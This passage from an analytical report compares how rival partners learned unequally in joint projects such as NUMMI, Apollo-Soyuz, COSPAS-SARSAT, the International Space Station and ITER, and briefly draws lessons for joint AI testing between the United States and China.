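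Technological similarity between partners helped learning only slightly at the start of an alliance, but moderate similarity helped a lot later. Firms with a wide range of technologies had an early advantage that faded. Schildt and colleagues suggest that how much firms can take in limits their learning at first, and how much they can put to use limits it later. One country might therefore learn more from a two-week joint test, and the other more from a five-year programme.

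In *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, Özman and Llerena found a similar curve in 128 technology alliances formed between 1984 and 1987. Learning increased with the length of the alliance up to a point and then decreased, and partners with more technology in common at the start learned more. Long alliances give people time to develop a shared understanding, but they also tie up staff and money that a firm might use better elsewhere.

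### Whether the better learner profits

*Asymmetric Learning Capabilities and Stock Market Returns* examines 610 research alliances in American computing and biopharmaceuticals between 1984 and 2003. It found that the firm with the greater ability to learn from its partner had higher abnormal returns, which are the part of a change in share price that general market movements don't explain.

The advantage was larger when the partners sold to similar markets, where each could more easily use what it learned against the other. It was smaller when they shared ownership, which gives each firm a stake in the joint result. These returns are based on share prices, so they show only that investors expected the better learner to profit.

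Mowery and colleagues found that firms in jointly owned ventures increased their citations of each other by about 1.1 percentage points more than firms with only a contract, although this difference was not significant in the smaller sample. Joint ownership might therefore let more knowledge pass between partners, as well as make them less eager to race.

### General Motors and Toyota at NUMMI

The best-known case of slow learning is New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), a car plant in California that General Motors (GM) and Toyota opened together in 1984. GM needed a small car and hoped to learn how Toyota built cars so well. Toyota wanted to ease trade tensions by producing in the United States, and to learn about American suppliers and workers before it built more plants there (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, *Stability and Change at NUMMI*, 1997). GM contributed an empty factory and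 sold the cars that carried its name. Toyota contributed $100 million and the design of the main product, and ran the plant from day to day.

The factory had been one of GM's worst. Its rate of unexcused absence was often above 20 percent, and the union had a backlog of more than 1,000 grievances, according to Helper and Henderson (2014). When NUMMI started production, 99 percent of its assembly workers had worked at the old plant, and its equipment was less advanced than that of GM's newer factories. Yet it came to match the productivity and quality of Toyota's plants in Japan. Wilms and colleagues note in *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* that a 1988 customer survey ranked its Chevrolet Nova second for quality among all cars sold in the United States.

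American workers could evidently learn Toyota's methods when Toyota managed them. GM had far more trouble using the methods in its other plants, and Helper and Henderson estimate that it took GM more than two decades to imitate them consistently. A GM vice-president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The manager knew at once that this wouldn't work, because photographs wouldn't show motivation or good relations with a union.

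GM could photograph devices such as the andon cord, which workers pull when they notice a problem. If they can't solve it within a minute, the assembly line stops. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, so managers had to trust workers to judge when a problem was serious enough to stop the line. Workers had to trust managers not to punish them for pulling the cord. Toyota had built this trust over years, and no manual could specify every situation where it would matter.

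*Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (Inkpen, 2008) recounts that GM at first copied individual tools without the teams that made them useful. The first advisers who returned from NUMMI, GM's joint venture with Toyota, also achieved little. They had learned a great deal, but their colleagues lacked a shared language for discussing it and had not agreed that the company needed it.

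Secrecy wasn't the obstacle, because researchers published detailed accounts of Toyota's methods in 1990 and 1991, and GM had supplied data for one of the studies and attended its meetings. GM could have read these publications without NUMMI, so they belong to the baseline. They also make it hard to tell how much GM learned from the plant itself.

GM did eventually learn from NUMMI. Jack Smith, who had led GM's negotiators when the companies set up the venture, became chief executive in 1992 and used its lessons in new plants. Inkpen (2005), in *Learning through alliances*, calls knowledge from NUMMI a key factor in GM's steady improvement in quality and productivity over the following years. He adds that most firms learn little from their alliance partners, so GM was not a failure by this standard.

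No one has measured GM's and Toyota's learning on the same scale, but Toyota probably put its lessons to use sooner. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, said that American suppliers resisted Toyota's approach at first but were performing very well after two years. Toyota also earned more from the same work, because cars with its name sold for over 20 percent more than nearly identical GM cars from the same line.

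Even so, GM probably didn't lose overall from NUMMI. Its share of the American market fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009, when it went bankrupt. Helper and Henderson attribute much of this decline to poor design, low quality and low productivity, problems that NUMMI could help correct. Toyota already planned to build in the United States and would probably have learned to work there without GM, though more slowly.

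NUMMI also shows that openness can be fairly safe if the partner lacks the organisation to use what it sees. Toyota opened its methods to its largest American competitor and kept most of its advantage for years. An AI laboratory could expect similar protection for a testing method that depends on an experienced team's judgement, but not for finished testing software that any competent engineer can run.

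### From firms to states

The findings about how people and organisations learn should also apply to governments. A government that sends two specialists to a joint testing centre may gain as little as GM did from its first advisers if nobody at home is ready to use what they learn.

Governments have fewer remedies than firms when a joint project goes badly. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, limited NUMMI to 12 years when it approved the venture, though it later dropped the limit. Ford and Chrysler sued to stop the project and settled in 1985. No regulator or court has comparable power over the United States and China. Firms can also end their rivalry through a merger, and a firm that loses a learning race can leave the market. A government can leave a joint project, but its rival will still be there and will keep what it learned.

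Shared ownership would also do less to calm rivalry between states than between companies, because jointly owning a laboratory would not give either government a stake in the other's security.

The patent studies are a particularly uncertain guide. Patents contain only written, public knowledge, so they miss tacit knowledge. Mowery and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the two kinds of knowledge flow together. This is reasonable for companies that patent their inventions, but a government would keep its most valuable military results secret. A rival could therefore learn a great deal from a joint project without any of it appearing in patents.

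Researchers can also only study alliances that firms agreed to form. Firms tend to choose partners whose patents they already cite, and firms that most feared what a partner would learn may never have signed a contract. The United States and China are more like the firms that stayed apart than the firms in these studies, so unequal learning could be a bigger problem for the two countries than the averages suggest.

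States can also lose more than companies. Hamel's American manufacturer faced a stronger competitor abroad, but the most it could lose was its business. A state that teaches a military rival how to make autonomous weapons more reliable may put its soldiers and cities at risk. It would need to consider the most damaging thing the rival could learn, even if the typical company alliance transfers very little.

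## Case histories from space: Apollo-Soyuz and the International Space Station

The United States and the Soviet Union took this kind of risk in the 1970s. Their space programmes used rockets, guidance systems and radios with obvious military value, yet in May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Premier Alexei Kosygin agreed that an American Apollo spacecraft would dock with a Soviet Soyuz. The two spacecraft met on 17 July 1975, 225 kilometres above the Earth, and the crews spent two days visiting each other and carrying out five joint experiments. American officials had worried since at least 1971 that the Soviets would learn more than the Americans.

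### How the two sides built Apollo-Soyuz

The official purpose of Apollo-Soyuz was to make rescue in orbit possible. American and Soviet spacecraft couldn't dock with each other, so neither country could help the other's crew. In 1970 the United States proposed a common docking mechanism, and the Soviets accepted. The chapter *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* in the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a report for the US Congress, gives two possible reasons why they accepted. They may have wanted technical help, because Soviet spacecraft had apparently failed to dock in 1968 and 1969, or they may have wanted the prestige of a joint flight. Only the first reason implies that they joined to learn.

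The negotiators first considered a Soviet docking with Skylab, the American space station that NASA launched in 1973. In *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, Jenks (2021) explains why the Soviets refused. In both countries' docking systems, a probe on one spacecraft entered a cone on the other. To dock with Skylab, Soviet engineers would have had to redesign much of their system and reveal sensitive details, perhaps without getting similar details from NASA. The Soviets would also have provided support services for an American station.

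The engineers agreed instead to put similar docking rings on both spacecraft. Each ring had three guides, which slid between the guides on the other ring when the spacecraft touched. Latches then caught, and one ring drew back, pulling the spacecraft together until they formed a tight seal. Either spacecraft could take the active part, so the engineers called the design androgynous. It also left the passage between the spacecraft clear, whereas the old probe and cone sat in it.

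Caldwell Johnson, who led the American docking work, had wanted four guides. He accepted the Soviet preference for three because he didn't think the number mattered, and some of his colleagues accused him of giving in. The Soviets later adopted the American design for the latches. Each country then built its own mechanism to the common specification.

The Apollo-Soyuz docking system was an early interface-only design, in which the sides agree on how their parts connect but keep the internal designs private. Vladimir Syromiatnikov, the lead Soviet docking engineer, wanted to standardise as few connecting parts as possible, so that each country could keep its own methods and components.

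Apollo's cabin contained pure oxygen, while Soyuz had a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen much like ordinary air. The Americans therefore built a docking module, a small chamber between the two spacecraft where visitors could adjust to the other side's air. With the module, neither country had to rebuild its own cabin.

Five joint working groups handled the mission plan, guidance, docking, communications and life support. Ezell and Ezell's *The Partnership* (1978), NASA's history of the project, describes the groups' meetings in Houston in July 1972. The groups wrote a document for each point where American and Soviet equipment would interact, and planned joint tests with two-fifths-scale models of the docking mechanism. The work was slow, partly because written explanations often caused confusion that a diagram could clear up at once.

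### What each side saw

The engineers couldn't limit what they shared to the interface, because each crew would depend on the other's spacecraft during the visits. To design the docking module, the Americans had to know how Soyuz supplied its air. The first Soviet diagram showed bottles of oxygen and nitrogen, but the Soviet specialists in Houston could not say whether Soyuz already had them or would get them later. NASA learned only much later that Soyuz carried no spare gas. This explained why the Soviets kept urging the Americans to reduce Apollo's leaks, which were ten times greater than those on Soyuz.

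It also helped explain the deaths of three cosmonauts on Soyuz 11 in June 1971. Their cabin had lost its air during the return to Earth, and they had no bottled oxygen to replace it. NASA asked the Soviets to consider an emergency air supply for the joint flight. The Soviets thought some valves in the American docking module needed a backup, and the Americans changed the design.

NASA learned by accident that the Soviets would have a second Soyuz ready to fly if the first one failed. Clarke Covington, an American mission planner, read about it in a Soviet proposal that he had an interpreter translate during the night. No Soviet engineer had mentioned it during that day's long argument about which country should launch first. The Americans had wanted to launch first because Apollo could stay in orbit longer and wait for a delayed Soyuz, but the second Soyuz removed that reason.

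Safety concerns also forced the Soviets to discuss their failures. According to *Reds in Space* (Ellis, 2018), NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, assured Senator William Proxmire that the Soviets had provided detailed information on Soyuz 11. Proxmire was not satisfied, and after another Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, he said that 28 percent of Soyuz missions had failed and called for an assessment by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Like the arms inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's model, NASA had to see more of the Soviet system than the docking itself required before it could trust that system.

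The Soviets took care to limit what visitors saw. Their space industry was part of a secret military complex, so the Academy of Sciences, which did not develop the spacecraft, dealt with NASA on its behalf. The Soviets also built a new test site for the project, away from their secret ones. Soviet engineers visited NASA's centres and the California factory of Rockwell, which built Apollo. NASA lent the Soviets radio transceivers of a type it had used on its lunar landers. The Americans were therefore more transparent, in Hamel's sense, though they had also published far more about their programme beforehand.

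The Americans still saw a lot. Jenks quotes Johnson's recollections of Soviet laboratories with cracked plaster, oiled wooden floors and poor equipment. These conditions made Johnson more impressed by the engineers, whom he considered first-rate. A satellite photograph could have shown NASA the size of a Soviet building, but hardly how well the engineers inside worked with what they had.

### The charge of a technology giveaway

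Many of the project's critics believed that the Soviets had joined to obtain American technology. Ellis found an early version of this charge in a May 1971 report from the US embassy in Moscow, which argued that the Soviets needed American technology for their space stations and were willing to accept political disadvantages to get it. That November, the CIA reported that Soviet engineers had reached the limits of their existing equipment, and that this was one of the main reasons for their interest in exchanging information.

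The charge spread to the press and voters. Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, pointed out how crude Soviet spacecraft were compared with Apollo. A constituent wrote to Senator Harrison Williams that the Russians were only picking American brains. Others compared the project to the large Soviet purchases of American grain in 1972, which had raised food prices in the United States and become a symbol of bad bargains with Moscow.

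NASA replied that the design prevented such a transfer. George Low, its deputy administrator, told Congress that for two cars to reach the same place at the same time, the drivers must agree on the road and the speed, but they don't need to agree on how to build the engines. In March 1974 another NASA official, Gerald Griffin, wrote to Senator Bob Packwood that each side was independently building its own systems to meet requirements that both had developed.

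Low's analogy is accurate for the docking mechanism, but unlike his drivers, the two sides also had to learn how each other's craft supplied air and spend time in each other's facilities. Some people on the project took the danger seriously. Thomas Stafford, the commander of the American crew, told the White House in 1974 that technology transfer was a complicated problem because the United States was seven to ten years ahead in many areas, especially computers and weapons.

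Critics thought such a lead meant that the Soviets had a lot to learn. In *The Partnership*, NASA's staff argued instead that the Soviets lacked the means to use what they saw. The staff considered Apollo's equipment out of date by 1975, and NASA was already replacing the type of transceiver it had lent. They argued that the Soviets couldn't have made the transceiver's components even if they had taken it apart, and there was no evidence that they had tried.

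The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1985 that experts still disagreed. Some thought the Soviets had gained valuable knowledge of command and control, of data relay systems, and of how Americans ran very complex projects. Others, including the Congressional Research Service in a 1980 report, had found no evidence that the joint flights had led to a harmful transfer to either side. Defence officials warned against underestimating the Soviets, who could put a piece of foreign technology into a weapon even if they couldn't reproduce it. That is a sound objection to the kind of argument NASA made about the transceiver, although an old lunar radio seems unlikely to have improved any weapon.

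### What each side could use afterwards

Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's space centre in Houston, thought management was the most useful thing the Soviets could have learned. They had seen how NASA set deadlines for each stage of a project, controlled its resources, and planned a flight while engineers were still designing the equipment. But he doubted they understood how this worked or could apply it to their own organisation. Stafford agreed. General Motors later had the same trouble understanding and applying Toyota's methods.

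The Soviets made some gains by preparing for the American visitors, without needing any American secrets. Jenks describes how American doubts about Soviet technology wounded the Soviets' pride and led them to modernise their mission control centre. The new test site became the permanent centre for testing equipment for Soviet international missions.

The Soviet government also gained prestige. American reports called Soyuz technically primitive, but Soviet newspapers quoted American specialists who supposedly praised its high technical quality. The joint flight made the two programmes look equal six years after Americans had landed on the Moon. This prestige was a private benefit that the Soviets could enjoy without the absorptive capacity needed to learn a management method.

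The United States mainly gained knowledge of a secret programme. Kraft said that NASA had discovered many things it probably would not have learned otherwise, though he conceded that it could have found out some of them by other means if it had had a reason to look. Supporters of cooperation told the Office of Technology Assessment that people should ask "who gets more of whatever they wouldn't have gotten otherwise". That test favours the United States, because Soviet engineers could read a great deal about Apollo in American publications, while American engineers had few ways to study Soyuz.

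Two pieces of evidence in the report support this view. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the scientific and technical information the United States received from the Soviets came through official exchange agreements. In 1982 the State Department also listed space cooperation among four agreements that benefited the United States more than the Soviet Union. Neither piece of evidence is specific to Apollo-Soyuz, and the 90 percent estimate doesn't measure how valuable the information was.

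The flight also kept NASA's teams in practice between the last Skylab mission in 1974 and the first flight of the Space Shuttle. Critics thought NASA could have done this better by flying another Skylab. The joint flight cost NASA $214.2 million, plus leftover Apollo equipment worth $100 million. A state can suffer a net loss from a joint project even if its rival learns nothing, because it had a better use for the money. But NASA had given up the second Skylab by mid-1971 because it would have taken funds from the Shuttle, so the joint flight probably didn't replace it.

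The docking mechanism stayed in use the longest. Syromiatnikov had been working on an androgynous design for Soviet spacecraft since 1968, and Jenks concludes that Johnson's team probably developed a similar idea at about the same time. The Soviets kept developing the mechanism after 1975 and put a version on their Mir space station. When the Shuttle flew to Mir twenty years after Apollo-Soyuz, NASA used a docking mechanism that Russian engineers had built. The United States had shared in the original design, but the continued Soviet work meant that Russia had the engineers and the current version when both countries needed a docking mechanism again.

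Plans for a second project failed for political reasons. In 1977 the two countries agreed to study a flight of the Shuttle to a Soviet Salyut station. American officials gradually dropped the idea from 1978, as relations worsened over human rights, and the general agreement on space lapsed in 1982 after Poland declared martial law. Each side kept whatever it had learned from the 1975 flight. When either government can end an agreement for unrelated reasons, both have a motive to collect their private benefits early.

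### How much the records can prove

Most accounts of what the Soviets learned from Apollo-Soyuz come from people with a stake in the answer. *The Partnership* is NASA's own history, and its assessment relies largely on interviews with Kraft, Stafford and Johnson, who had run or flown the mission or designed parts of it. They knew the equipment better than any critic did, but they also had strong reasons to say that they had given nothing away.

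The critics Hotz and Proxmire could judge the project's cost and the published record of Soviet accidents, but they didn't see the technical meetings. The intelligence reports that Ellis found come from 1971, before most of the joint work, and show what American officials feared the Soviets wanted, not what the Soviets obtained.

Soviet memoirs fill some gaps, but many appeared decades later. Alexei Leonov, who commanded the Soyuz crew, insisted 35 years later that the spacecraft had docked over the river Elbe, where American and Soviet soldiers had met in 1945. Jenks writes that they apparently docked over Spain. The Soviet flight director recalled that the Americans had fired thrusters by mistake during a second docking, jolting both spacecraft, and had denied it until they saw the flight data. Syromiatnikov remembered that the Soviets were partly at fault too.

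These records can establish what the two sides exchanged, who visited which building, and what people at the time believed, but not how much Apollo-Soyuz had added to Soviet capabilities by 1980. For that, a historian would need internal records from Soviet design bureaus showing that engineers adopted a specific American method and didn't get it from a journal article or a spy. Without such records, the lack of evidence of harm is only weak support for the claim that no harm occurred. It is stronger evidence against a large transfer, because a major advance in Soviet computers or mission planning would have been hard to hide from American intelligence for long.

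### Rescue satellites that exchanged almost nothing

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided most of this argument in COSPAS-SARSAT, a satellite system that finds aircraft and ships in distress. Canada and France were the other founding partners. The four countries signed an agreement in 1979, and the first satellite, a Soviet one, went into orbit in June 1982.

An emergency transmitter sends out a radio signal, which a passing satellite relays to a ground station. The signal's frequency appears to change as the satellite moves towards the transmitter and then away from it, and the station uses this change to calculate where the signal came from. A control centre then alerts the rescue service closest to the transmitter. With the newer transmitters, the system could locate an emergency to within about 2.5 kilometres.

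COSPAS, the Soviet half, and SARSAT, the Western half, were separate systems that could each work alone. The partners agreed on radio frequencies and coordinated launches and orbits so that either side's satellites could serve the other's ground stations. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the two sides exchanged no technology, and the United States did not help develop any foreign ground station. Engineers met mainly at planning sessions. The satellites contained equipment that either military might have considered sensitive, but neither side had to let the other inspect it.

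By April 1985, the system had helped to rescue about 374 people. None of them came from the Soviet Union or its allies, because Soviet aircraft and ships did not routinely carry the transmitters. More than 200,000 American civilian aircraft carried them, and Americans accounted for half of the 312 people rescued by October 1984. The Soviets had launched three of the five satellites, and for long periods the system relied on those alone.

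By a simple count of benefits, this project was therefore much more unequal than Apollo-Soyuz, and the Soviets gained less. Yet it survived the breakdown of relations in the early 1980s that ended most other joint work in space. The Soviets could have benefited more at any time by putting transmitters on their own ships, and a rescued American pilot did not make the United States a more dangerous enemy. In Powell's terms, the weight on this gap in benefits was close to zero. The Soviets also had little reason to fear what the Americans might learn, so both sides could let the system grow.

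The same separation limited what the project could do. It suited a problem that the partners could split into separate parts linked only by a radio signal. Engineers can't work that way when they need to find out why a spacecraft lost its air, and neither can testers who need to find out why an AI model didn't follow its instructions.

### Shuttle-Mir and the International Space Station

After the collapse of the Soviet Union, the United States began paying Russia to cooperate. In 1993 the Clinton administration invited Russia to join what became the International Space Station. Before building it, the partners flew together to Mir. NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million for these flights and related work, and later increased the amount. From 1995 to 1998, seven American astronauts took turns living on Mir, and the Shuttle docked with it nine times.

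NASA had the most to learn about long stays in orbit. Its longest flight had been 84 days on Skylab, while the Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov had just spent more than 14 months on Mir. Shannon Lucid spent 188 days in orbit in 1996, which let American doctors observe their own astronauts' bones, muscles and moods over such a period. The Soviets had exchanged medical data with NASA since the 1970s, so NASA already had some of this knowledge. But data about Russian crews could not give American flight controllers experience in supporting their own crew for half a year.

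Much of what NASA's staff learned came from things going wrong. In February 1997 an oxygen generator caught fire on Mir. In June a cargo ship hit the station and punctured one of its modules, and the crew had to quickly cut cables to close the hatch. NASA's staff watched their Russian colleagues keep an old station working with repairs that weren't in any manual, and much of the knowledge they gained this way was tacit.

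Russia gained less new knowledge than the United States, but it got financial and practical support, which it needed more. Its space budget had collapsed, and American money and Shuttle deliveries helped keep Mir running and its engineers employed. A Russian company also built Zarya, the first module of the International Space Station, with American funding. The two sides exchanged different things, so comparing only what each learned would miss most of what Russia gained.

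The payments also had a security purpose. American officials feared that unpaid Russian engineers would sell their missile skills to other countries. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia agreed not to transfer the technology for making a powerful type of rocket engine to India, and the space contracts helped make up for the lost business. If the payments kept even a few missile designers in Russia, the United States benefited in a way unrelated to the space station.

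It is unclear how well this worked. In 2000, the US Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia by law because it was concerned about Russian help for Iran's missile programme. The contracts could support companies that built spacecraft, but not every institute that had missile experts and no money. On the other hand, nobody knows how many engineers would have left without the contracts.

Apollo-Soyuz joined two complete spacecraft in 1975, and either crew could undock and fly home at any time. Neither side could easily detach its part of the International Space Station. The Russian part has relied on electricity from American solar panels, while the station as a whole has relied mainly on Russian engines and cargo ships to stay in orbit.

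The United States became even more dependent after it retired the Shuttle in 2011. Ellis notes that American astronauts then had to travel on Soyuz, whose basic design had changed little since Soviet times. NASA spent almost $4 billion on Soyuz seats for itself and its partners between 2006 and 2020, and the price of a seat rose from about $21 million to more than $80 million. NASA was using its partner's skill rather than acquiring it, a distinction Hamel draws. It knew how to build spacecraft but had no alternative to Soyuz ready, so Russia could charge more. The dependence ended in 2020, when the American company SpaceX began to carry crews.

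Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely tested the partnership. Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Russian space agency, publicly made threats about the station's future, and his successor announced in July that Russia would leave after 2024. But that same month, the American and Russian agencies agreed to exchange seats, so that each country's spacecraft would carry one of the other's crew members. The station would then still have both American and Russian crew members if either country's spacecraft had a problem. Russia later agreed to stay until 2028.

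Mutual dependence changed the incentives that Khanna and his co-authors describe. Most of the station's value exists only while both partners keep operating it, so a partner that has learned all it wants still has a reason to stay. But dependence is safe only if each side would need about as long to replace the other, and it gives each government leverage over people in orbit. It also took decades of shared work and more than $100 billion to create.

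### China's exclusion and its own station

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China without special permission. Its supporters feared that China would steal technology with military uses, and they objected to working with a government that violates human rights. Congress has renewed the amendment in later spending laws.

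The amendment did not keep China out of space. A few months after the amendment passed, China launched a small experimental station, Tiangong-1. It launched the first module of its permanent station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and completed the basic structure in late 2022. Crews have lived there continuously since June 2022.

In 1992, almost two decades before the amendment, Chinese leaders approved a programme that was meant to end in a space station. The first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003. These dates don't support some critics' conclusion that exclusion forced China to build its own station. China might well have built Tiangong even as a partner in the International Space Station.

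The same dates make it hard to show that denial slowed China down. It may have, since Chinese engineers had to solve many problems without watching NASA solve them. But in the 1990s China bought technology and training from Russia, which had decades of experience with crewed flight. Chinese spacecraft also dock with an androgynous mechanism that looks much like the Russian one, although it is unclear how closely Chinese engineers followed it. If they did follow it, a design that Americans helped develop in the 1970s reached China without any Chinese-American project.

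Exclusion has had more certain drawbacks for the United States. NASA has fewer chances to see how Chinese engineers work, and seeing how Soviet engineers worked was the main American gain from Apollo-Soyuz. China also does not depend on American equipment to run its station, so the station creates no shared interest like the one that kept American and Russian controllers talking after 2022. Exclusion could still be justified if cooperation would have given China a skill that it could not have obtained elsewhere and that would have improved its weapons. No public evidence identifies such a skill, though the people best placed to know of one would probably keep it secret.

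The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1985 that other Western countries were already working with the Soviets in space, so the United States could control the flow of knowledge only by cutting itself off from its partners as well.

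## Case history from fusion: ITER

American law has kept China out of most of NASA's work since 2011, but the two countries have been equal partners throughout in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which strong magnets hold hydrogen hot enough to fuse. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), but it will not generate electricity.

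The project goes back to a proposal that Mikhail Gorbachev made to Ronald Reagan in 1985. The United States left in 1999, during the design stage, and returned in 2003, when China also joined the negotiations. The seven members, which signed the founding agreement in 2006, are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

### How the bargain works

Europe, as host, covers 45.6 percent of the construction costs, and the other six members cover 9.1 percent each. The ITER Organization's *ITER Members* explains that about nine-tenths of these contributions are in kind, meaning members deliver finished parts, systems or buildings instead of money. Each member has an agency that orders the parts, mostly from its own companies and laboratories. The project uses its own accounting currency to value every part, so a member gets the same credit for a magnet regardless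 of what it costs to make.

ITER's members chose to contribute in kind so that each would have an industry able to build the next reactor. They could instead have given money to the ITER Organization, which runs the project, to buy each part from the best bidder. They valued the work enough to bargain over it. To settle the dispute over the site, Europe offered Japan work equivalent to about 10 percent of the construction costs, taken from Europe's own share, the European Commission reported at the time. The members probably wanted the jobs and contracts as well as the learning.

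Every member also has a right to the project's knowledge. The founding agreement, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), sets different terms for different kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Terms for other members' public fusion research | Terms for other members' commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions made during ITER work | Free, permanent licence | Licence on terms at least as good as outsiders get |
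| Older inventions that ITER needs | Free, permanent licence | Owner must try to offer the part or a licence on reasonable terms |
| Older trade secrets that ITER needs | Owner must try to sell the part or a licence | Owner must try to offer the part or a licence on reasonable terms |

*The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a shared database where companies and agencies declare their inventions and other members can search for ones to license.

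The agreement also weakens the motive to learn quickly and leave. Any member except Europe may give notice of withdrawal once the agreement has been in force for ten years. A member that leaves keeps its licences but still owes its full share of the construction costs, so leaving early saves it little.

### Why equal access need not mean equal learning

The licences cover know-how only if someone has documented it. An American laboratory can get a free licence for a Chinese method of making magnet supports, but it doesn't get the skill of a welder who has already made dozens of them. Such tacit knowledge stays mostly with the member that built the part. A joint AI testing project would have the same limitation even if it gave both countries every report and all the software.

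The preamble to the agreement reflects this difference. In it, the members promise to share scientific and technological benefits equally for research purposes, but other benefits only "on an equitable basis". Members may also withhold technology when their export control laws require it.

A member also needs somewhere to use what it learns. If it is building its own tokamak, its engineers can try an ITER design within a few years and discover what they have misunderstood. Without one, the drawings stay in the database and the engineers move on to other work, much as General Motors' first advisers returned from NUMMI to plants that weren't ready for them.

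### China and the United States compared

China and the United States have the same share of ITER but build very different parts, which the ITER Organization (2025) lists in its annual report for 2024. China makes all the magnet supports, all the correction coils and all the feeders, which bring power and coolant to the magnets. It also makes 65 percent of the conductor for one set of magnets and about half of the blocks that shield the vessel from radiation. The United States makes the central solenoid, the large magnet at the centre of the machine. It is also responsible for the main cooling system, the equipment that injects frozen fuel, and the system that processes the exhaust gas.

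These assignments don't obviously favour China. The central solenoid is among the hardest parts to make, and any future power plant of this type will have to recover fuel from its exhaust.

The next table adds figures from *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) by Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ITER construction costs | 9.1% | 9.1% |
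| Credit for work in kind, end of 2024 (ITER units) | 190,038 | 110,427 |
| Staff at the ITER Organization, end of 2024 | 97 | 41 |
| Public fusion funding, 2022–2025 | €5.45 billion | €4.97 billion |
| Part of this spent on ITER components | €0.43 billion | €0.55 billion |
| Private fusion funding, 2022–2025 | €1.50 billion | €2.41 billion |
| Fusion devices operating | 7 | 11 |
| Fusion devices under construction | 2 | 3 |
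| Live fusion patent families | 1,335 | 438 |
| Fusion publications | 22,591 | about 50,300 |

The staff figures may matter most for tacit knowledge, because people at the site see how all the parts fit together. China has 8.9 percent of the staff, almost exactly its share of the costs, while the United States has 3.8 percent, less than half of its share. The agreement calls for staff numbers to reflect contributions, so the United States is making little use of an opportunity to learn that is open to it.

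Credit for in-kind work is a weaker sign of learning, because it also depends on the project's schedule. Members earn it as they complete their parts, and the project needed many of China's parts early, such as conductor and power converters.

Some Chinese figures are less impressive than they look. About €3.73 billion of the public funding went to companies under state control. Much of that is the registered capital of two companies, whose owners may not have paid it in full. Without this money, Chinese public funding would be €1.72 billion, about a third of the American figure. About 95 percent of the Chinese patent families have no published member abroad. Chinese papers have received about 10 citations each, compared with 24 for American ones.

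China's advantage is that its own programme resembles ITER. Its EAST tokamak began operating in 2006, the year the members signed the ITER agreement, and in January 2025 it sustained a plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, for 1,066 seconds. A newer tokamak, HL-3 in Chengdu, now runs supporting experiments for ITER. BEST, under construction in Hefei, should produce its first plasma in late 2027 or early 2028 and is meant to release as much fusion energy as it consumes by about 2030. Nearby, China is building a large centre for testing reactor components. It plans to follow BEST with a demonstration reactor, CFEDR, in the 2030s. Engineers who have made magnet parts for ITER can expect to make similar parts for these machines.

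The American programme is broader but less like ITER. Half of the active American devices are neither tokamaks nor other established designs, and the greatest recent American success came from lasers. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy from a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. The main new American tokamak is SPARC, which the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts and hopes to start in 2027. In a new fusion plan published in October 2025, the Energy Department dropped its earlier aim of leading construction of a pilot plant, because start-ups were already working towards one.

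American companies can still learn from ITER. *Industry Impact* (2026), a fact sheet from the American agency US ITER, reports that more than 800 companies in 46 states have contributed, many of them to components that nobody had made before. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) notes that ITER is also passing knowledge to private fusion companies. This should help the United States in particular, since its private fusion companies have raised the most money.

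### Whether Chinese suppliers learned from ITER

The clearest case of learning concerns superconducting strand, the fine wire that carries current through ITER's magnets without resistance at very low temperatures. Western Superconducting Technologies, a company in Xi'an, made all of China's share, 174 tonnes of one alloy and 35 tonnes of another, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2017). The company had to pass a long series of development and qualification tests, and it worked closely with strand makers in other countries.

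The ITER Organization's *China completes its superconducting strand program* (2017) credits this work with raising the Chinese strand industry to world-class status. Arnaud Devred, who was in charge of ITER's superconductors, recalled that the company had started with "new products, new workshops, new equipment and, above all, new people". He and the Chinese agency were speaking at a celebration, so they were unlikely to play down the achievement. But Devred had also seen the early difficulties, and a company that already knew how to make the strand would be unlikely to have had so many.

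ITER physicist Richard Pitts said that China had learned a great deal from ITER and was now applying it to its own advances, according to the Deccan Herald's *Clean, limitless energy exists. China is going big in the race*. Chinese suppliers have also begun to win ITER work beyond their country's original assignment. The Southwestern Institute of Physics in Chengdu and a partner company won a bid to design and build the system that will coat the inside of the vessel with boron, according to China Daily's *Chinese researchers achieve technological chain integration in ITER's wall treatment* (2026). The winning bid is better evidence of skill than a statement like Pitts's, but it doesn't show where the skill came from.

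Much of China's fusion expertise came from outside ITER. China acquired a Soviet tokamak in 1991, rebuilt it and had it running by 1994. The plasma physics institute in Hefei then built EAST, and it based its conductor work for ITER on technology from EAST, according to the ITER Organization's *ASIPP successfully qualified first toroidal field conductor sample*. China therefore gave some of its ITER work to people who already knew how to do it.

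China also learned about fusion through collaborations other than ITER. It developed its most modern tokamak with French help, and an expert quoted in The Wire China's *China and the U.S. take split approach to fusion* says that American collaboration supplied many of the physics tools used to design BEST. All this belongs to the baseline of what China would have learned without ITER.

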